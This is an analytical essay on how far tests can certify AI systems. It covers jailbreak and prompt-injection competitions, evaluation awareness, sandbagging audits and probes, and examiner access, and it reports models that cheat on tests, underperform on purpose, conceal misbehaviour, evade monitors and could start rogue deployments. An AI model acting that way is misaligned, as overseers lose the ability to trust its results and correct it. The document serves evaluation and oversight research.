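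Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken but cannot prove that it is secure. They deliberately gave their attackers ample resources and did not measure how much effort it would take to break each defence. Their attacks show that the clean results from earlier tests were poor evidence of security, but a certifier could not use this study to decide whether a layperson would break a defence in a day.

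The UK AI Security Institute has measured the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards by how long its own specialists take. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by a researcher at the institute, gives figures of 10 minutes and 7 hours for models released about six months apart. The institute's testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

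The time testers need to get past a model's safeguards varies with the subject and the company. Davies said it took five hours for requests about biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also said testers needed about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and about five hours for others. A certifier should therefore not use a result about biological weapons to support a claim about medical advice.

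The seven hours also cover only the first discovery of the attack. They do not include the specialists' years of training, and someone who gets the finished attack from them may need only minutes to use it. A certificate could reasonably state that 60 untrained people, each with one working day and the ordinary chat window, failed to obtain an overdose from a named version in a given month. No amount of testing would justify certifying that the assistant "cannot be jailbroken".

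### Tests without common rules

Critics can object that red-teaming reassures the public without showing that a system is safe. Companies decide what counts as a successful attack, testers use whatever methods they like, and the public hears that experts spent thousands of hours attacking the system.

Adversarial testing lacks common rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that missing technical standards make results difficult to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no multidimensional protocol that developers applied consistently across the leading models. Developers differed in their threat models, in the number of attempts they allowed and in how they judged success. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) argues that bias and noise enter at several stages of the evaluation process. The meaning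 of "universal" also varies. FAR.AI uses it for an attack that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one subject, whereas Anthropic's bounty required answers to every question.

The number of attempts alone can change whether a system passes or fails a test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to get 22 AI models to break the rules they had been given as agents. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 simulated workplaces and other settings. Automated judges first decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and participants could appeal to human experts. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once at every type of task.

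Afterwards the organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt per task, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the tasks. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules on nearly every task. Two honest certifiers could therefore disagree about the same model because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. The success rate also depends on whether attempts or user sessions are counted. In the competition, about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, but the published average success rate, which counts user sessions, is 12.7%. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance and reporting results for that number.

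Shared testing rules matter much less when an attack succeeds than when it fails. If a tester gets a medicines assistant to recommend an overdose and someone else can reproduce the result, the fault exists whatever protocol the tester followed. The objection that adversarial testing is theatre applies mainly to tests that find no faults, because that result can come from a weak test as easily as from a strong system.

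One way to check whether an attack failed because the test was too weak is to see whether the same test finds faults in weaker systems. Timm and colleagues tested models from four companies with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled with expert guidance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
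| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. A perfunctory test would not have separated the models so sharply, so the clean results for Claude and GPT are informative, but only about attacks of this kind. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which broke most of the defences Nasr's team examined. They present their test as a minimum standard, so failing it shows that a system lacks up-to-date protection, but passing does not show that it is secure.

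Random search also tests only a small fraction of the possible attacks. The team counted more than 100 million possible combinations of the methods in its collection. None of the 1,000 random attacks was a universal jailbreak, but even if they were an even sample, 0.3% of the combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal. Experts can find these far more efficiently than random search can. Against Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

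A certifier can test her testers by asking the maker for a copy of the medicines assistant with ten planted weaknesses. If the testers find eight, she has some reason to take their failure on the real version seriously, but if they find only two, that failure means little. The planted weaknesses should differ in kind and difficulty, because testers who find the easy ones may still miss subtle ones.

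### Estimating the faults that remain

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct faults testers have found against the effort spent. It usually flattens as testing continues, and its shape can help a certifier estimate how many faults remain.

The simplest estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the faults that testers have met only once:

chance that the next failure reveals a new fault ≈ faults seen exactly once ÷ all failures seen

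Suppose testers of the medicines assistant record 60 dangerous answers and trace them to 30 faults. Twelve of the faults appeared once and eight appeared twice. The next dangerous answer has about a 20% chance (12/60) of revealing a new fault. Ecologists use a related formula to estimate how many species they have missed. They square the number seen once and divide by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 144/16, or nine missed faults. This is a minimum, so the assistant probably has at least 39 faults. If further testing brought the total to 300 dangerous answers and left only three faults seen once, the chance that the next answer would reveal a new fault would fall to 1% (3/300).

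These formulas assume that the testers keep searching in the same way, so the estimates cover what those testers would find with more time, but not what someone with a different idea would find. In the drug-pair example, repeated tests of the 500 listed pairs would produce a flat curve even though the dangerous pair was not on the list.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a follow-up to the 2025 competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In the follow-up, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants planted instructions in emails, files or web pages that an agent would read. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

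For every model, successful attacks increased roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. For several models, the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found an effective approach and started reusing it. A certifier who stopped at 4,000 attempts would have underestimated how often later attacks on those models would succeed.

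Individual participants greatly affected the results. The team identified five groups of closely similar attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of the groups each came from a single person. The largest group contained 63 attacks and covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. If its inventor had not entered the competition, those models might have looked considerably better.

A curve of successes is not a discovery curve, because many successes can exploit the same weakness. All 63 successes in this group of attacks may exploit one. If they do, a certifier who counts them as 63 faults, each seen once, will greatly overestimate the chance of finding something new. Counting them as one fault adds 62 repeats to the total, which lowers the estimate even though the repeats give no information about other weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but near-copies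 remained. Prizes can distort the count further. The 2025 competition paid partly for the number of successes, which encourages people to repeat what works, whereas a prize for the first success on each task encourages them to try other tasks.

The curve of faults found may also flatten because the testers are tired or the easily earned rewards have been claimed. The certifier should therefore record the hours worked as well as the faults found, and bring in new testers before concluding that few faults remain. If the new testers quickly find faults that the first team missed, the curve flattened because of the first team's limits.

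### Contrived failures and ordinary harm

Many successful attacks look nothing like ordinary use, so doubts about their relevance to patients are largely justified when the claim is about how often a system fails. An attack success rate of 8.5% in a competition does not measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, and OpenAI's hard prompts predicted changes in real failure rates less well than its replayed conversations did.

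Dziemian and colleagues make a similar concession, treating their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message. Their participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. The bound does not cover attackers who can adapt over several exchanges, because participants could not continue a conversation after the agent responded.

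The objection that attacks are contrived does not apply to a resistance claim, which concerns people who contrive failures on purpose. A contrived input can also become common once somebody shares it, and it may work on systems other than the one it was found on. When Dziemian's team reran selected attacks from the competition on other models, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to break, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

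The same could happen to the medicines assistant. A tester might find a strange phrase that makes it recommend an overdose but that no patient has ever typed. If the phrase later appears on a popular forum and people use it in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, it will produce 100 dangerous answers a day, ten times the maximum rate the maker claimed.

Other contrived tests uncover faults that patients already encounter. No patient would ask about 500 drug pairs in a row, as an examiner might, but the dangerous pair harms people who ask about it for ordinary reasons. To tell these cases apart, the certifier can search the archive for each trigger the testers found. She would find about ten conversations a day about the drug pair. If she found no uses of the strange phrase in ten million randomly chosen conversations, she could conclude that it had appeared in at most about 3 in ten million.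 She could then give the maker some time to fix the fault, but she would have to keep watching for the phrase.

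## Systems that behave differently when tested

Suppose one version of the medicines assistant has no hidden objective, while another steers patients towards one manufacturer's products except when a conversation looks like a test. A certifier asks both versions the same 10,000 questions and gets impartial answers from both. She cannot tell from the transcripts which version is which, and asking a million more questions of the same kind would not help.

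Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build their case on this problem. The argument has five steps:

1. An absence claim rules out a property even if it has never shown itself.
2. A system could have the property and suppress every sign of it during tests.
3. Its test record would then match that of a system without the property.
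4. A record that both systems would produce has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the certifier's odds unchanged.
5. Test behaviour alone therefore cannot establish an absence claim.

The weak point is the assumption that the system suppresses every sign, which usually requires it to recognise the tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be imperfect, and small imperfections matter. Suppose the biased assistant shows its bias in 1 of every 100 conversations that it takes for real. If it recognises 90% of the certifier's 10,000 questions as tests, it takes the other 1,000 for real, and the impartial version is about 23,000 times as likely as the biased one to produce a clean record. If it recognises 99%, the ratio falls to 2.7, and at 99.99% it is 1.01. A system doesn't need evaluation awareness to hide an objective that stays dormant until a certain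 date.

The argument does not undermine a claim about a rate measured in real use. If the assistant gave no dangerous answers in 300,000 randomly chosen conversations with patients, those patients were safe from it, whatever its reasons for behaving well. But a model that expects some conversations to go unrecorded could behave differently in them, which is a further reason to ask what a maker has excluded from the logs. The argument does apply to rates measured in artificial tests, though models seldom recognize replayed real conversations as tests.

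A failed attack is weaker evidence that a model resists attacks if the model responds more cautiously to people it identifies as testers than to real attackers.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have already certified a product that could detect when it was being tested. US law requires an emissions certificate for each new car model, and Volkswagen obtained them for diesel cars whose software monitored steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In the official laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while its steering wheel barely moves. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the pollution controls in full. It reduced them on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency found that nitrogen oxide emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit.

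Volkswagen's software reduced diesel emissions when it detected a laboratory test, so repeating the test would not have exposed it. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that the cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, after driving them with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were withholding approval for its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

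The researchers succeeded because the claim concerned emissions on the road, which they could measure. The same approach would work for the assistant's rate of dangerous answers, but not for an objective that has yet to affect any patient. Volkswagen's engineers had also written their test detector as ordinary code, which an inspector with the source could have found. But a model's evaluation awareness can arise in training, and no line of code contains it.

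### Models that reason about their tests

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced how o3, an OpenAI model, became more aware of being tested. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They studied a period of training that was meant to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training. On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI had not trained it on those tests.

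Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" as a broader term for reasoning about graders and oversight outside the scenario. In one scenario, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Incentives seem to matter more. In a quiz where the model learned that a high score would block its release, its reasoning about being in a test increased over training. When the researchers changed the rule so that a low score would block release, they found no such increase.

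The effects of later training varied widely between scenarios. In a scenario that strongly pushed the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the late stages of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about graders. In the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

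A model's written comments about tests also do not always reflect its ability to recognise them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave an early version to the UK AI Security Institute, which spent three working days testing whether the model would sabotage safety research. The institute compared the early version with two earlier Claude models.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
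| Mentioned being in a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

A certifier who counted only the model's own remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, when the model's ability to recognize tests had actually grown. The last row is somewhat reassuring, because the model failed to identify more than half of the single tests. If it answered candidly, it was still far from the perfect recognition that the indistinguishability argument assumes. The institute found no sabotage, but cautioned that the model might sabotage research very rarely, or only when it was confident of not being caught.

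Apollo Research received early versions of Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026 but made no formal assessment of the model. Preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo expected to learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time. Anthropic published a joint statement that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. In effect, Apollo judged that a misaligned model would have been about as likely as an aligned one to produce the same clean result. A less careful examiner could have run the same tests and reported finding nothing seriously wrong.

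### Misbehaviour in plain view

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

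| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the affected runs removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR instead relied on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

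The model also concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it partly reassuring that these faults were visible enough for OpenAI to notice and report, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or feigning good behaviour in training. METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models, its willingness to share incidents, and its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning.

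If visible faults make hidden ones less likely, a model with few visible faults should cause more concern, other things being equal. METR accepts this, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A certifier who rewarded clean records alone would encourage developers to remove the evidence that METR found useful. Visible faults also provide only limited reassurance. Catching a model that cheats clumsily on software tasks shows that the monitoring detects clumsy cheating, but a model could be careless about small rules while hiding something more important.

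### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in a test, can undermine claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on some tasks unless the input contained a "password", which in one case was a change of formatting. The password let the organisers prove that the models still had the ability.

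A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the first had trained the models. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train them. A classification counted as correct if the team gave a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, or a benign model at most 50%.

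| Model | What it was | Investigators' probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

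The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. They were initially confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. But its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Yew was a copy of the investigators' trusted reference model, with extra layers that did nothing. They found its behaviour suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the investigators may have overstated their confidence.

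The investigators exposed Cedar by training it repeatedly on a single correct answer to a question from the test, after which its performance recovered. They ran out of time to try the same training on Oak's hacking tasks, but later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. However, training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab's score on difficult science questions rose by 10 points, which helped keep the investigators wrongly suspicious of it.

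A certifier can better estimate a model's ability by training it on a correct example of the task before measuring its performance. This holds whether or not the model was sandbagging, so she may not need to find out. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term precaution. It requires permission to train the model, and someone has to produce a correct example of the dangerous task. Training on other tasks did not reliably work, because it could miss a model that underperformed only selectively.

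These results do not provide a detection rate for real systems. The researchers built ten models, five of them for an easier trial round, and one team investigated them. A model trained directly to underperform can do so without planning its deception in writing, so it may be harder to catch than one that writes out its plans. But a password-locked model may be easier to restore through training than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals and resists that training.

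### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasoning is the easiest internal evidence to read, but it helps only if the model writes down what matters. Anthropic instructed Claude models to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, but Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, more often than earlier models in the same setting. Developers' assurances that they have not trained against the reasoning therefore matter, but they cannot guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

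Anthropic also checked whether the reasoning contained a hidden code. It trained one copy of the base model on Opus 4.6's reasoning about mathematics and another on paraphrases that would have erased most such codes. The two performed about equally well, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. The test provides little evidence about reasoning that the model never wrote down.

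A probe looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity instead. Researchers record the activity while the model plays, for example, an honest character and then a dishonest one, and train a simple classifier to separate the two. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. False alarms would still outnumber correct detections if deception were rare. If 100 of the medicines assistant's million daily conversations were deceptive, the probe would flag nearly all of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones.

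Probes also have to work on a model that someone may have designed to defeat them. In the sandbagging contest, Taylor and colleagues found raised deception scores for Cedar across many tasks, but the investigators did not trust the probe enough to act on them. Double negatives and repeated answer options set off the probes on Baobab and Oak, as the other team had hoped. On Oak, the probe scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had the password. The investigators discovered that the Oak probe was unreliable when they told the model to underperform and the probe's score did not rise.

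Researchers can also alter the model's internal activity. Anthropic found several patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and suppressed them one at a time. Suppressing one of them moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions. Suppressing the others, or random patterns used for comparison, had much smaller effects. Ordinary tests may therefore understate how readily the model helps people who mean harm. But Anthropic also suggests that suspecting a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would help the model resist misuse in real use too.

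In tests of blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero even when the internal patterns linked to test awareness were suppressed. The suppression did not remove all awareness of the test, so this is not strong evidence of good behaviour outside tests. Anthropic used another model to translate internal activity into words and found that Opus 4.6 often still represented the blackmail scenario as a test, even in runs where it didn't say so.

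Developers can also compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. If a model learned to sandbag partway through training, later checkpoints might do worse on dangerous tasks than earlier ones. Anthropic looked for clear declines among about 200 such tasks and found eight. It attributed three to refusals, two to tests that were nearly saturated and prone to cheating, and one to a quirk in short contexts. It had no clear explanation for the last two, which both related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation. Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of check could easily miss subtle, unspoken sandbagging.

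Comparing a model's internal activity across training checkpoints can reveal changes that don't show up in test scores. In the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method revealed a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. Anthropic found no similarly worrying change in Claude Opus 4.6, but it inspected only the patterns whose activity had changed most.

### Searching for a planted objective

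*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic tested whether investigators could discover an objective that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Different teams had different access, and according to Seth and Sankarapu, those with interpretability tools, which help researchers study a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without access to data.

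The result supports giving certifiers deeper access, but it does not show how much the interpretability tools helped, because the teams also had access to different data. Seth and Sankarapu add that the successful teams had favourable conditions that outside evaluators do not normally get under current rules.

Taylor and colleagues point out that the exercise also had no benign models designed to provoke false alarms, unlike their own sandbagging contest. Finding a planted objective shows that investigators can succeed when there is one to find, but every certifier also has to decide when to stop looking in a model that may have none. In the first phase of the sandbagging contest, investigators wrongly suspected all three benign models.

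### How much behaviour can support

Seth and Sankarapu conclude that laws and policies increasingly call for assurances that behavioural tests cannot provide. They reviewed 21 laws, codes and other frameworks and found none whose claims outsiders could fully verify with the access they usually have. They accept behavioural tests as evidence of bias, of robustness to specified inputs and that a model has an ability, but object to using them to show that a model has no hidden objective, does not deceive or lacks catastrophic abilities.

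Part of this conclusion depends on how they read the rules. They checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, relied on secondary sources for the rest, and had to infer the unstated assumptions behind some rules. They acknowledge that many regulators may have asked for documented procedures because those regulators knew proof was unattainable.

Seth and Sankarapu describe interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer supports a safety claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, a comparison of the model before and after safety training, and activation patching, which replaces part of the internal activity to see whether the behaviour changes. An outside verifier would reproduce the results in a sealed computing environment. Seth and Sankarapu consider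 probes and smaller-scale patching practical for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but they do not yet consider the full set of methods practical for the largest models.

The pilot would not test the claims that most concern Seth and Sankarapu. It accepts only claims that a verifier can settle using a set of test cases, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. This excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective, because nobody knows which cases would reveal one. Internal evidence has a similar problem, because a probe may find nothing if it was designed to detect the wrong pattern. Seth and Sankarapu recognise that the method may fail, and say that regulators should then narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

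Those who rely on convergent evidence reply that a certifier can have good reasons to judge a system safe without proof. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, as summarised by METR (2026), makes this kind of case. Anthropic found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals from simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of trial use or outside testing. It also argued that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from this assessment. The second claim is a reply to the indistinguishability argument, since a model that cannot keep up a pretence will eventually leave a record different from a safe model's.

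But the claim that a model cannot hide its goals is also a claim that something is absent, and the model might underperform on tests of that ability. Anthropic had one test of whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection before release. The model clearly performed below its full ability, for reasons Anthropic did not establish. This undermined the company's confidence in the results, and it had no replacement test ready. The argument that models are unable to hide their goals will also weaken as they get better at recognising tests and acting without written reasoning.

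Combining several kinds of evidence helps much less if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a safe model would always pass four checks, and a model with a hidden objective would pass each of them half the time. If the checks fail independently, the dangerous model passes all four 1 time in 16, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of safety. If instead 40% of dangerous models can recognise all four checks and pass every one, the combined ratio is only 2.5, even though each check still misses half of all dangerous models. A fifth check that the same models would recognise hardly changes the ratio, but one that they could not recognise, and that still caught half of them, would roughly double it.

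## The examiner's access, time and independence

The maker decides what a certifier may inspect, how long she has and what she may publish, and so largely determines whether she can run a check that the model will not recognise. These terms affect how much weight a result deserves, even if the test questions stay the same.

Suppose an examiner has an 80% chance of finding a serious fault in the medicines assistant if there is one, and never reports a fault that isn't there. She is five times as likely to give a clean report if the assistant is sound as if it is faulty, a likelihood ratio of 5 (1 ÷ 0.2). Now suppose the maker quietly hires three such examiners, who work independently, and publishes only the most flattering report. A faulty assistant will get at least one clean report 49% of the time, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 2. If the maker hires only one examiner but removes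 half of the serious findings from her reports, the ratio is 1.7.

A maker's veto over publication cannot turn a bad report into a clean one, so a clean report from a single examiner keeps its ratio of 5. But patients who see no report cannot tell whether the maker vetoed one or never commissioned one.

The examiner's access and time largely determine the 80%. Who chooses her, who pays her and who controls her report determine how much of what she finds reaches the people who rely on the report.

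### Three levels of access

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it.

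| Level | What the examiner gets | What she can check | When it might suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box access, minimal information | The model's answers, sometimes with its written reasoning; its standing instructions; a list of safeguards; the company's assertions about its own tests | Obvious weaknesses and a rough level of ability | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
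| 2: grey-box access, substantial information | Also the probabilities of possible answers, some internal activity and permission to train the model on her own data; the company's test methods and the error rates of its filters | Abilities that ordinary prompting misses; gaps in the safeguards | A significant jump in capability |
| 3: white-box access, comprehensive information | Also full access to internal activity and filters; a breakdown of the training data; complete internal test reports and transcripts | Hidden behaviour that questions alone miss; whether the company's reported results are right | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

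Charnock and colleagues believe that the levels correspond to three phrases in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They expect the standards to change. The boundaries between levels also differ between works. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model's written reasoning as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues place it in the middle category, so a certificate that says only "grey-box" doesn't tell readers exactly what access the examiner had.

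An examiner with the first level of access to the medicines assistant can ask about a pair of drugs and read the answer, but much of what she learns about the maker's own tests consists of yes-or-no assurances, like those OpenAI gave METR. The second level lets her calculate how likely a dangerous answer is instead of asking the same question 29 times. The third lets her search the training data for a drug company's marketing leaflets instead of taking the maker's word about them.

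What the examiner can do with her access depends on how much time she has. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer examination causes delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a version that differs from the one she tested.

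Companies have real reasons to resist deeper access. An examiner who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture, which are trade secrets. Access to the model's internal activity and gradients (the signals that adjust its weights in training) could help her reconstruct some of the weights. A version of the model without safety training would help a dishonest examiner carry out a cyberattack. An honest examiner who works for several companies may still accidentally pass know-how between them.

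Attackers can also target examiners. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents from 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

Many of these risks come from letting material leave the company, which Charnock's team points out is not necessary. Examiners can work on the company's premises, or send instructions to a model whose weights stay on the company's servers. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record which files an examiner opened. Some more advanced tools, such as sealed computing environments that let outsiders analyse a model without seeing it, must become more efficient and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale.

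Charnock and colleagues also suggest that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weaker, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing has not shown that it would gain from opening its training data. A common safeguard, the non-disclosure agreement, may also let the examiner learn what she needs but prevent her from telling the public how she knows it.

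### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried to loosen such restrictions in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and presents the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company answered METR's questions about how it used and monitored AI agents internally. Each also gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, including the model's unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about the model's capabilities and the pace of progress.

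METR assessed whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring.

That conclusion combines direct examination with attestation. METR tested the models itself, but much of what it knew about the companies' monitoring came from the companies. It could check part of this at Anthropic, where a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research later did the same for three weeks at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. METR lists no such exercise at Google or Meta.

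The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR first wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Until a company had approved any of those facts, it could leave the pilot without explanation, so a fifth company could have joined and left without readers learning of it.

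METR noted redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information.

METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

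All these pressures favour a kinder report. METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments was unwelcome to the companies, so a wish to please them is unlikely to explain it. The reassuring finding, that the agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, deserves more scrutiny because a missing detail could have weakened it. The report is also little use to an insurer who wants to know which of the four companies is most careful.

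### Reading a company's case and checking its facts

Anthropic periodically publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR reviews them. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), drew on redacted and unredacted drafts and other material from the company. METR reviewed two sections of the August 2026 report on very different terms, so the two reviews are useful to compare.

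*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers call their review relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions before publication.

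The section on automated research got a much deeper examination. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR analysed internal data supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the gain came from AI itself.

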